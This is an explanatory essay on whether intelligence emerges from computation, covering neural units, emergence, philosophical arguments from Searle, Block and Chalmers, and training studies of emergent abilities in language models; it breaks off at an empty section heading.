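# Does intelligence emerge from computation? What artificial neural networks and the human brain can each show

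## Neurons, artificial units and what "emergent" means

Intelligence is the capacity to learn and to solve a wide range of problems, including new ones. People have it, other animals have it in varying degrees, and some computer programs now show a good deal of it. Many neuroscientists and AI researchers think that in all these cases intelligence arises when very large numbers of simple parts exchange signals, and that it matters little whether the parts are brain cells or numbers in a computer. In *Where Intelligence Really Comes From*, the psychologists Suri and McClelland write that brain cells "do very simple things, but through their interactions, our minds arise." On this view, brains and machines share computation, which means turning inputs and internal states into outputs by a rule that can be stated without naming the material that carries it out.

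An artificial network is a set of numbers in a computer's memory, so a researcher can read every part of it, change any part and run it again. Nobody can do that with a living brain. People often conclude that artificial networks should be easier to study than brains. But intelligence might well arise from simple parts in both and still be as hard to explain in the network as in the brain.

Neither claim is about consciousness. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a system conscious when there is something it is like to be that system, whereas intelligence concerns what a system can do. These definitions allow a system to have one without the other.

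### How a neuron signals

A neuron is a cell with a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside is about 70 millivolts below the outside, according to OpenStax's *How Neurons Communicate*, though the figure varies with the type of neuron and the species. Signals from other cells push the voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold of around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage rises rapidly to about +40 millivolts. Those channels then close, other channels let potassium ions out, and the voltage falls back. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, lasts about a millisecond and travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon, without shrinking.

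A spike either happens in full or does not happen. In *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials*, Byrne compares it to a fuse, which burns no brighter when lit with a hotter flame. A stronger stimulus produces more spikes, not bigger ones. In H. K. Hartline's early recordings from the optic nerve of the horseshoe crab, very dim one-second flashes had no effect on the nerve, while brighter ones set off spikes whose number rose with intensity.

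The axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses, most of which are chemical. When a spike arrives, calcium enters the axon's tip and causes small packets there to release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into the gap between the cells. The neurotransmitter opens channels in the receiving cell. Depending on the chemical and the channels, the receiving cell's voltage moves towards the threshold (excitation) or away from it (inhibition). The signal takes about a millisecond to cross. At the less common electrical synapses, channels join the two cells directly and current passes almost at once. The receiving cell adds up the signals that arrive at about the same time, and the net change in voltage determines whether it fires. The designers of artificial networks started from this simple picture, which leaves out much of the biology of neurons.

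### Artificial units, training and language models

An artificial unit keeps the adding-up and drops nearly everything else. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A positive weight corresponds to an excitatory synapse and a negative weight to an inhibitory one. The unit's output for a given input is called its activation. In the oldest designs, f is a threshold that gives 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so the bias sets how hard the unit is to switch on. A common modern choice gives 0 for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. The activation is then more like a neuron's firing rate than a single spike.

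The function f has to be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. If f were a straight line through zero and the biases were zero, two successive layers would compute W₂(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are their tables of weights. That equals (W₂W₁)x, which is a single layer with different weights. The philosopher Havlík (2025) also says in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that extra layers would add nothing without nonlinearity.

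Engineers do not set the weights of a large network by hand. Training starts from random weights and a stock of examples. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula scores the error, E. A method called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight at once, how E would change if that weight rose slightly. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

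new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After many steps, the network may handle cases that were not among its examples. Havlík describes a network that has learned to recognise cats, including cats in pictures that were not used in training. The ability is spread across the weights, and no single unit or layer has it.

A language model is a network trained first to predict the next piece of text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. To produce text, a program picks a piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. After the initial training, developers usually train the model further, for instance on sample conversations. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into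 the weights, so any ability the model has in either must come from training.

### Three units that do what one cannot

A whole can do something that none of its parts can do, and this is easiest to see in a case small enough to check by hand. The task is to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on, a function logicians call "exclusive or", or XOR.

A single threshold unit cannot compute it, whatever its weights. Suppose the unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ reaches some threshold t (in the formula above, b = −t). It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t is greater than 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each at least t. But then, with both inputs on, the sum is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit fires when it should stay off.

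Three threshold units can compute XOR. The unit h₁ fires if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, and h₂ fires if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2. The output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ is at least 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the link from h₂ to the output makes the network compute "at least one input is on" instead, so the capacity comes from how the units are connected. It is also fully explained by the parts, since anyone who knows the three rules and the wiring can fill in the table.

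### Weak and strong emergence

On the broadest definition, an emergent property is one that a whole has and its parts lack, and that arises from how the parts are organised. Chalmers thinks this definition is far too broad, since it covers filing cabinets, decks of cards and XOR gates. Scientists usually mean weak emergence, in which a property follows from the parts but nobody would have expected it from looking at them. The properties of an XOR gate follow too obviously from its parts to qualify. A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle.

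Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, replaces "unexpected" with something more exact. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by working through the system's behaviour step by step. Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions. Will it grow for ever? The rules settle the answer completely, but the only known way to get it is to run them. (It stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

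Chalmers and Bedau disagree about whether emergence depends on the observer. In a 1990 note appended to his 2002 text, Chalmers treats emergence as partly psychological, because it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. Bedau considers it a formal fact about which derivations exist, so even an unlimited calculator would have to simulate a system to derive its emergent behaviour. If Bedau's account applies to intelligence, complete access to a network will not automatically bring understanding. One can always derive the network's behaviour by running it, but Bedau concedes that such derivations may be too detailed and shapeless for anyone to follow, and may hide a simpler explanation at a higher level. Finding out whether trained networks have such explanations requires experiments.

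Chalmers argues that if a property is strongly emergent, meaning that it does not follow from the physical facts, nature must contain further basic laws that connect the two. He believes that consciousness, not intelligence, is the only clear case. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, finds no sign that strong emergence plays any part in current science.

Scientists who call intelligence emergent therefore nearly always mean the weak kind. Bedau lists neural network research among the fields that rely on it, and Chalmers gives such networks as a standard example of high-level behaviour that one could deduce, perhaps with great difficulty, from simple units. Havlík leans towards something stronger, calling emergent qualities "a new order of existence". But Havlík's evidence, that nobody can in practice predict when a network will acquire an ability, supports only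 weak emergence, as does Havlík's acceptance that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell have proposed a stricter definition of emergence, which a surprising new ability does not meet by itself.

Even in the weak sense, "emergent" explains little. The computer designer Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, pointed out that the shape of a snowflake follows from the forces between water molecules, and that it would be very convenient if thought followed from randomly connected neurons in the same way. Hillis objected that this idea offers no guidance on how to build such a system and no insight into why it would work. To call intelligence emergent is to claim that an explanation in terms of the parts exists, without giving that explanation.

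### Three levels of explanation

We can also explain a system at one level but not at another. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical realisation of that procedure. Marr's example was a cash register. The problem is addition, which is the right operation partly because the order in which a customer hands over the goods should not change the bill. The procedure might be to add the digits from the right and carry. The physical realisation might be toothed wheels in an old register and transistors in a new one.

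Knowing which problem a network solves is not enough to know how it solves it. A second network can compute XOR with one unit that fires for "x₁ and not x₂", another that fires for "x₂ and not x₁", and a third that fires if either of those two does. Its outputs are the same as in the table, but unlike the first network, it never counts its inputs. An observer who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell the two networks apart, but could do so by silencing a unit. Without h₂, the first network also responds when both inputs are on, while the second, without one of its first two units, fails to respond to one of the two cases in which only one input is on.

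### From McCulloch and Pitts to connectionism

The idea that thinking is a kind of calculation is much older than computers. In *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo and Piccinini find it in Thomas Hobbes, who described reasoning as adding and subtracting. They credit the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts with first explicitly linking the study of the mind to Alan Turing's abstract computing machines.

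McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the all-or-nothing spike. If a neuron either fires or does not, one can treat its firing as a statement that is true or false, and a network of neurons as a piece of logic. They gave small nets for "or", "and" and "and not" (the second XOR network above needs only "or" and "and not") and showed how to combine them into larger ones. One of their nets reproduces an illusion in which a cold object touched briefly to the skin feels hot. The neurons in these nets were heavily idealised. A single active inhibitory synapse stopped a neuron from firing, and the wiring never changed. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nervous systems learn. They showed that one could replace a net that learns with a fictitious fixed net that behaves identically, but warned that this did not explain how the real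 one worked: "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

Donald Hebb and Frank Rosenblatt introduced learning to the study of neural networks. Hebb proposed in 1949 that experience alters the connections between neurons, and Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 was an early trainable network. The physicist Hopfield (1982) used the word "emergent" in the title of a famous paper, *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. In magnets and fluids, huge numbers of simple interactions produce orderly large-scale patterns, and Hopfield asked whether memory might be such a pattern.

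In Hopfield's model, every unit is on or off and can connect to every other. Storing a pattern raises the weight between two units that share a state in that pattern and lowers it between two that differ. The units then update at random moments, each switching on or off according to its weighted input. As long as the weights are the same in both directions, a quantity analogous to the energy of a magnet never rises, and the network settles into a stable state, often a stored memory. With 30 units and five stored patterns, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time when it started with up to five units wrong, and about 20% of the time when it started with twelve wrong. Recall broke down once the number of patterns passed roughly 15% of the number of units.

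No unit in this network contains a memory, and the model tolerates the failure of individual units. This fits what people mean by emergence better than XOR does. Hopfield could still derive a fair amount of this behavior mathematically. For 100 units and ten patterns, his theory gave a probability of about 0.4 that a stored pattern would survive without error, and the simulation gave 0.6. So a collective property can have a short, if rough, mathematical explanation. Completing a stored pattern is still far from solving new problems.

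Connectionism, the programme of explaining mental abilities by networks of simple units, grew quickly in the 1980s. Suri and McClelland recall that David Rumelhart tried to model how people understand stories with the rule-based AI of the day, grew frustrated, and turned to neural networks with McClelland. Geoffrey Hinton, who came from computer science, also wanted to build intelligent machines with them. Suri and McClelland now say it is no coincidence that human and artificial intelligence are both emergent. They may be right, but the success of artificial networks alone cannot establish this, because two systems can solve the same problem by different procedures.

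The second claim, about ease of study, also has a problem. Havlík quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2023 that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, including the simple arithmetic in each unit, but did not understand why that arithmetic produced the behaviour they saw.

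## Philosophical arguments on whether computation is enough for intelligence

The success of artificial networks leaves open whether computation is what makes a system intelligent. A sceptic can say that the networks produce the same outputs as an intelligent being without being intelligent. Philosophers were arguing about this decades before any program could hold a decent conversation, and most of their arguments are about what intelligence is rather than how well programs perform.

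### One function, many materials

In 1936 Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads, writes and erases symbols on a long tape according to fixed rules. He showed that one such machine, U, can compute whatever any other machine, M, computes if M's rules are written on U's tape. U is called a universal machine. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Agüera y Arcas (2025), an AI researcher at Google, points out that one could build U from pencil and paper, gears, silicon chips or even chemicals in a test tube. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that the same function can run on many substrates, or physical materials.

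Functionalism extends the idea to minds. It is the view that something is a mental capacity because of what it does, whatever it is made of. In *What is functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block explains it with a machine that reads 1s and 0s and reports whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s.

| Current state | If the input is 1 | If the input is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Output "Odd", go to S2 | Output "Even", stay in S1 |
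| S2 | Output "Even", go to S1 | Output "Odd", stay in S2 |

S1 and S2 are defined entirely by their places in this table. A coin could serve as the machine's memory, with heads for S1 and tails for S2, if somebody turned it over at every 1. Functionalists think beliefs, memories and skills are defined in the same way, but with vastly larger tables.

The argument that a computer can be intelligent then has three premises: the same function can run on different substrates, intelligence is a function that the brain carries out in people, and a computer can carry out that function too. If all three are true, a computer that carries out the function is intelligent in the same sense as a person. Agüera y Arcas writes that "imitation is the real thing" if we understand intelligence in functional terms.

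Turing proved the first premise, but only for computations. Whether the second premise is true depends on what we mean by intelligence. If intelligence is a capacity to learn and solve problems, it is hard to see what it could be other than a function. Someone who thinks intelligence also requires understanding what one's words mean can more easily reject the premise, and the most famous objection starts from that view.

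Chalmers (2012) defends the third premise in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993. As far as anyone knows, a computer can calculate what the basic laws of physics imply, so it can simulate the parts of a brain and therefore the whole. Brains may rely on quantities that vary continuously, while a digital computer works in steps, but Chalmers thinks the brain's own noise would drown out any difference in, say, the tenth decimal place. The simulation might not do exactly what the brain would have done on a given day, but it would do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different.

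The physicist Roger Penrose has speculated that thinking depends on effects of quantum gravity that no computer can calculate. Chalmers replies that current physics contains no sign of such effects. Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas also appealed to Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They argued that people can see that these statements are true. But people could do so only if they could tell whether any given formal system is consistent, and Chalmers sees no reason to think they can.

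### Life, prediction and matter

Agüera y Arcas argues that life is itself computational, in response to the common feeling that a computer cannot be intelligent because it is not alive. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how an organism can build another like itself. He worked out that it needs a tape of instructions and a constructor that reads the tape and follows it to assemble molecules. The tape must include instructions for building the constructor, and the organism must be able to copy the tape. Biologists later found that DNA is such a tape and that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, act as the constructor. Agüera y Arcas considers von Neumann's constructor a universal Turing machine whose symbols are molecules, and concludes that bodies were computing long before there were brains.

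This is a good answer to anyone who finds computation alien to biology, but it does not show that a computer can do whatever an organism does. Agüera y Arcas gives the example of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell. Our cells make it by different processes with and without oxygen, and the body can use it either way. So making ATP is multiply realisable, but the product still has to be ATP, and a program that models the process makes none. Chalmers makes a similar point about digestion. Like every physical process, it carries out some computation, but a computer could carry out the same computation without digesting anything.

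A computer that simulates adding two numbers really adds them, whereas one that simulates digestion does not digest any food. The problem-solving part of intelligence seems to be like addition in this respect, because it produces information, such as an answer or a decision. Computers can produce information too, and an answer is just as correct when it comes from a computer.

In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas also suggests that prediction may be the whole of intelligence. This is a hypothesis about which function intelligence is, and it needs evidence from brains and trained networks, because Turing's result does not favour prediction over any other function. Language models make the hypothesis appealing, since training them to predict also leaves them able to do many other things. But it could become trivially true if we define prediction so broadly that it excludes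 nothing. For example, choosing a chess move counts as prediction if we describe it as predicting what a strong player would do.

Bratton, in *Foreword*, calls computation part of how the universe works. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made similar remarks to popular audiences. Inc42's *Why Did The Father Of ChatGPT Say Humans Aren’t Special?* reports that he told an audience in New Delhi that he no longer saw intelligence as a "really special human thing" but as a fundamental property of matter. The summary site TubeGraph paraphrases him as saying on the All-In podcast that AI is an emergent property of matter, akin to a rule of physics. Altman's two claims differ, because a fundamental property, such as electric charge, is one that the smallest parts already have, so it cannot also be emergent. The second claim is closer to functionalism, but a functionalist would credit the organisation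 of the matter and not the matter itself, since most matter solves no problems.

One can also accept that the brain computes but think that today's AI computes the wrong thing. Advocates of older, rule-based AI held that rational thought requires explicit symbols. Agüera y Arcas finds this hard to maintain now that neural networks reason without them. The physicist David Deutsch believes that human brains evolved a universal ability to reason, and that nobody will be able to program truly creative AI before understanding how that ability works. Agüera y Arcas wrote in 2025 that this view would become tenuous once AI clearly added to human knowledge, as it has since done in mathematics.

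### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Suppose a surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to every pattern of incoming signals exactly as the neuron would have. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before, and so does the person. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one at a time. If the person could learn Portuguese before the operations, it seems they still can.

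The argument depends on a premise Chalmers calls organisational invariance, while the gradualness only makes the story vivid. A property is an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Most properties are not invariant in this sense. Flying is not, because an aeroplane's parts can interact on the ground as they did in the air. Being a tube of toothpaste is not, because the tube could be filled with peanut butter instead. Chalmers argues that most mental properties are invariant, except those, such as knowledge, that depend partly on the outside world.

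For capacities like learning, Chalmers relies on the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who defined such states by their causes and effects. On that definition, two systems with the same causal pattern have the same capacities. Chalmers needs a further and more disputed argument for conscious experience, though not for intelligence. In it, he imagines switching back and forth between a piece of brain and an equivalent chip.

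The argument depends on a chip that copies everything about the neuron that matters to the rest of the brain, including the slow changes involved in learning. A chip that kept behaving as the neuron did on the day of the operation would leave the person unable to learn anything new. If neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread beyond the synapse, or do complicated processing inside a single cell, the chip must reproduce that as well. Biologists and engineers would have to find out whether a chip could do this. Even a complete success would be evidence only about a copied brain. Nobody made language models by copying a brain, so the argument does not directly support the idea that they are intelligent.

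### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His examples were programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people know that he didn't, and Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained information about restaurants.

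Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which Chinese shapes to pass out when certain others come in. The people outside treat the incoming papers as stories and questions and his replies as answers, but he does not know this. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

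According to the "systems reply", the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes him, the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. If a defender says there are now two systems in one head, Searle replies that they are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which symbol follows which.

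Chalmers sides with the systems reply. He imagines turning a brain into the Chinese room in steps. First, a tiny demon takes over the work of each neuron. Then the demons hand their work to their neighbours, one at a time, until a single demon does everything. The pattern of cause and effect survives at every stage, and ends up in marks on paper or in the demon's memory. Chalmers says we should not expect the demon to share the system's mental life, any more than it would share the experiences of an ant that crawled inside its skull.

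Searle had considered a similar case, in which a man opens and closes the valves in an enormous system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the neurons' firing and lack the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding.

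Searle's inference from the man's lack of understanding to the system's looks weak to me as a proof. A person can be unable to do something that a part of that person does. Few people could calculate the distance of a cup from the small differences between the images in their two eyes, but their visual systems do. The systems reply shows that the man's lack of understanding doesn't settle whether the system understands, but it doesn't prove that the system does. Searle has a point when he complains that the reply merely asserts this.

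Searle's argument matters much less if intelligence means the capacity to learn and solve problems. He assumes that the room's answers are perfect. He also allows any program, so the rules could include instructions for revising the rules, and the room could learn. He identifies no problem that the room would fail to solve. He denies that the room understands what it is doing, which matters a great deal only if understanding is part of intelligence.

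Searle accepted that machines could be intelligent. He considered the brain a machine, and wrote of artificial machines, "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He also allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different material. But he denied that a program could be enough by itself, because a program is only a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shapes. Chalmers replies that this confuses a program, which is abstract, with a computer running it, in which voltages physically affect one another much as neurons do.

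### Can a wall run a word processor?

That reply assumes that some physical systems run a given program and others do not. Searle denied this in a 1990 address, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He argued that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs, so we would learn nothing about the brain from the fact that it computes.

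The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a related argument in 1988, and the odd-and-even machine can show roughly how it works. Given the inputs 1, 0, 1, the machine starts in S1, moves to S2, stays there, and returns to S1. The molecules in a wall are never in quite the same arrangement twice, so we can take four successive arrangements over a few seconds and label them S1, S2, S2 and S1. Under these labels, the wall has passed through the same states as the machine.

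Chalmers answers that the labels must also fit what would have happened with other inputs. If the second input had been 1 instead of 0, the machine would have gone back to S1, but nothing about the wall ensures that the wall would then have been in an arrangement labelled S1. On his definition, a system implements a computation only if every combination of state and input in the table would reliably cause the correct next state and output, including combinations that never occur. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) develops this answer to Putnam in detail.

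For complicated computations, Chalmers also requires separate parts of the computation's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. This makes a system very unlikely to implement such a computation by chance. A computation whose state has 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each state has a rule for what follows it. He estimates that the chance of an arbitrary set of physical states obeying all the rules is below one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

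Searle had conceded that a tighter definition of computation, one that included causal relations, could probably deal with the wall example. He thought a deeper problem would remain. Mass is a physical feature of things, he argued, but a voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. An object found in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it would not function as a chair until somebody used it or regarded it as one. Likewise, we could find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but calling it a computation would add an interpretation from outside.

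I think Chalmers has the stronger argument here. Although we choose the labels, we do not choose whether the right transitions follow when the inputs change, and programmers test their programs to find this out. The paper *Searle's Wall* adds that, on Searle's treatment of computation, even our personal computers would run no programs.

Chalmers accepts that, on his definition, a single system can still implement many computations at once. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that one system might therefore simultaneously implement computations that belong to different minds, and that this undermines the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. The problem seems milder for capacities than for minds, because it is strange to think of several minds sharing the same circuits, but not strange for one computer to play chess well and draughts badly.

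### A table that holds every answer

Turing also proposed what became known as the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine meant to show that we cannot define intelligence as the ability to give sensible replies to whatever the judge types.

In Block's thought experiment, programmers first list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in that time. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have said. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine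 looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It would converse sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the judge typed. Yet Block argues that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

Block says a programmed machine can still be intelligent. If engineers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of for that conversation. Block compares it to a man who can play brilliant chess without being good at it, because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

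Block also does not require an intelligent being to work as we do. He argues that if we met Martians who behaved like us, and psychologists found that their minds used quite different methods, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out only one kind of inner process. He admits that he cannot say exactly what the lookup machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" in how it processes information.

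Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge makes just 20 remarks and chooses each from only 1,000 sentences, the conversation can take 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different paths, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. This does not defeat Block's argument, which only requires the machine to be possible in principle, because a definition of intelligence has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones. But the machine's size matters when we judge real systems. No real system can store an answer to every question, so one that copes with a very wide range of new questions must be producing its answers in some other way.

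The machine also poses a problem for definitions of intelligence that include learning. If the judge makes up a word and explains it, the machine will use the word correctly ten minutes later, because the programmers prepared for that conversation too. Judged by its behaviour, it has learned the word, and we can deny this only by looking at how it produced the reply. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this conclusion and argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, rather than the nature of its inner processes.

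A functionalist can accept Block's example, although Block hoped it would encourage doubts about functionalism. The machine produces Aunt Bertha's outputs without the pattern of inner causes that produces them in her, and on Chalmers's account that pattern is what matters. Chalmers cites Block's tables as a reason not to base the case for AI on behaviour. The example is a stronger objection to the claim that imitation is the real thing. In Turing's construction, U reproduces M's results by working through M's rules, whereas a program that passes a conversation test has matched only the results.

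### Bodies and living tissue

Searle said that a computer simulation of a storm will not leave us wet, and asked why a simulation of a mind should be different. Agüera y Arcas classes this as an objection from embodiment. Chalmers replies, as he does about digestion, that a hurricane needs wind and air by definition, whereas a mental capacity may need only the right organisation.

Others think a body matters because words get their meaning from seeing, touching and using things. Some of Searle's critics at Yale suggested that a robot with a camera, arms and legs, controlled by a computer inside it, would truly understand. Searle replied that the man from the Chinese Room could take the computer's place, with some of his incoming symbols coming from the camera and some of his outgoing symbols driving the motors. The man would not know this, and would still only be matching shapes. Searle also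 noted that his critics were conceding that handling symbols is not enough without the right connections to the world.

Chalmers similarly admits that no computation inside a head can guarantee knowledge, since whether someone knows that it is raining depends partly on the weather. He thinks this is harmless because a brain can't guarantee knowledge either, and the computation only has to supply what the brain supplies. I find this convincing for capacities such as proving theorems, but other capacities also require the right connections to the body or the world. A cochlear implant works only if it turns sound into signals in the auditory nerve, and a program that can plan a meal still needs something like hands to cook it. So a computer may need a suitable body to solve some problems, but that doesn't show that its computation isn't intelligent. We need experiments to find out whether a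 system could learn enough about the world without ever acting in it.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, a view about consciousness that people sometimes cite against intelligent machines. In work published in 2025 and 2026, Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on our being living organisms and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. He treats intelligence as a separate matter and grants that AI may already be intelligent. If Seth is right, a computer could solve every problem a person can solve without being conscious. It would follow that the computer is not intelligent only if intelligence requires consciousness, which Seth does not claim.

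Part of Seth's case does bear on intelligence. He doubts that what a brain does can be separated from what it is made of as neatly as software from hardware. If he is right, the chips in the replacement story may be impossible to make, or may have to be very similar to living cells. Either would weaken the story as an argument for intelligence in other substrates. A system with a completely different organisation could still be intelligent, as the Martians were despite their unfamiliar methods.

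### What the computational view commits one to

None of these objections shows that the idea of intelligence by computation contradicts itself. But anyone who holds it has to accept that a person with a rulebook, a pencil and an enormous amount of time could be part of an intelligent system without understanding anything the system did. Anyone who also agrees with Block about the lookup machine has to accept that perfect answers are not enough for intelligence, and that how a system arrives at them matters too.

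Chalmers calls his version minimal computationalism because it makes few claims about which computations matter. It does not require the brain to resemble a desktop computer, follow explicit rules or manipulate symbols with meanings. It would be threatened if thinking depended on physics that no computer can calculate, or on infinitely precise quantities. Otherwise, it is compatible with almost anything neuroscientists might find, which makes it easy to defend but not very informative. Given a definition of intelligence, philosophical argument can establish that a system with the right organisation would be intelligent, but not that a particular brain or language model has that organisation.

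## Training experiments on how abilities arise in artificial networks

To study how abilities arise, researchers train networks of different sizes and test them at different stages of training. The most disputed finding is that some abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. They called these emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from the smaller models, which did little better than guessing.

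Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report figures from Deep Ganguli and colleagues on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the weights and biases that training adjusts) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Yet the models' loss, which measures how badly they predict text, fell smoothly as they grew.

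### Does the scoring create the jump?

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jump comes from all-or-nothing marking. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. Suppose a ten-token answer is marked correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the answer is marked correct with probability p¹⁰.

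| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Accuracy per token less than doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the score rises about six hundredfold. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by counting how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, and the curves became much smoother. They also argued that short tests miss what small models can do. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

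Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor way to score arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The objection is fair, because people who ask for a sum want the right answer. But if a finer measure lets researchers anticipate the improvement, the ability is no longer unpredictable, whichever measure matters more to users.

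Some sudden jumps in ability remain when researchers change how they score the answers. Wei and colleagues found that loss often improved smoothly when accuracy jumped, but that performance on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French, jumped even with partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On several tests, the models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured how much probability the models gave to the right answer. Models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss, so size seems to have mattered mainly by lowering the loss.

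In 2025 Sun and Wang looked at many more models and saw no jumps. They analysed two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found gradual and sometimes wavy curves on all twelve tests they examined.

A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, described in an updated version of Berti and colleagues' survey, may explain part of the disagreement. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small networks at each of several sizes, on tasks such as counting, with different random starting weights. Near the critical size, the networks fell into two groups, one that learned the task and one that failed. The share that learned it rose smoothly with size, but anyone who trains only one network of each size, as companies do with their largest models, may see a jump. Havlík cites another experiment on starting weights, in which changing one weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ altered the trained network as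 much as choosing all the weights afresh.

So scoring produces some of the sudden abilities but not all of them. This matters for forecasting, but it does not settle whether the abilities are emergent in the sense of arising from how the parts work together. Havlík notes that if companies had only ever built large models, nobody would have seen a jump, yet the abilities would have arisen in the same way. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, describe the reverse case, a jump that nobody would call emergence. A program that lacks its final loop does nothing useful until somebody adds the loop, and then it works at once. Finding out what a network has acquired requires looking inside it.

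### A network that adds by turning numbers into angles

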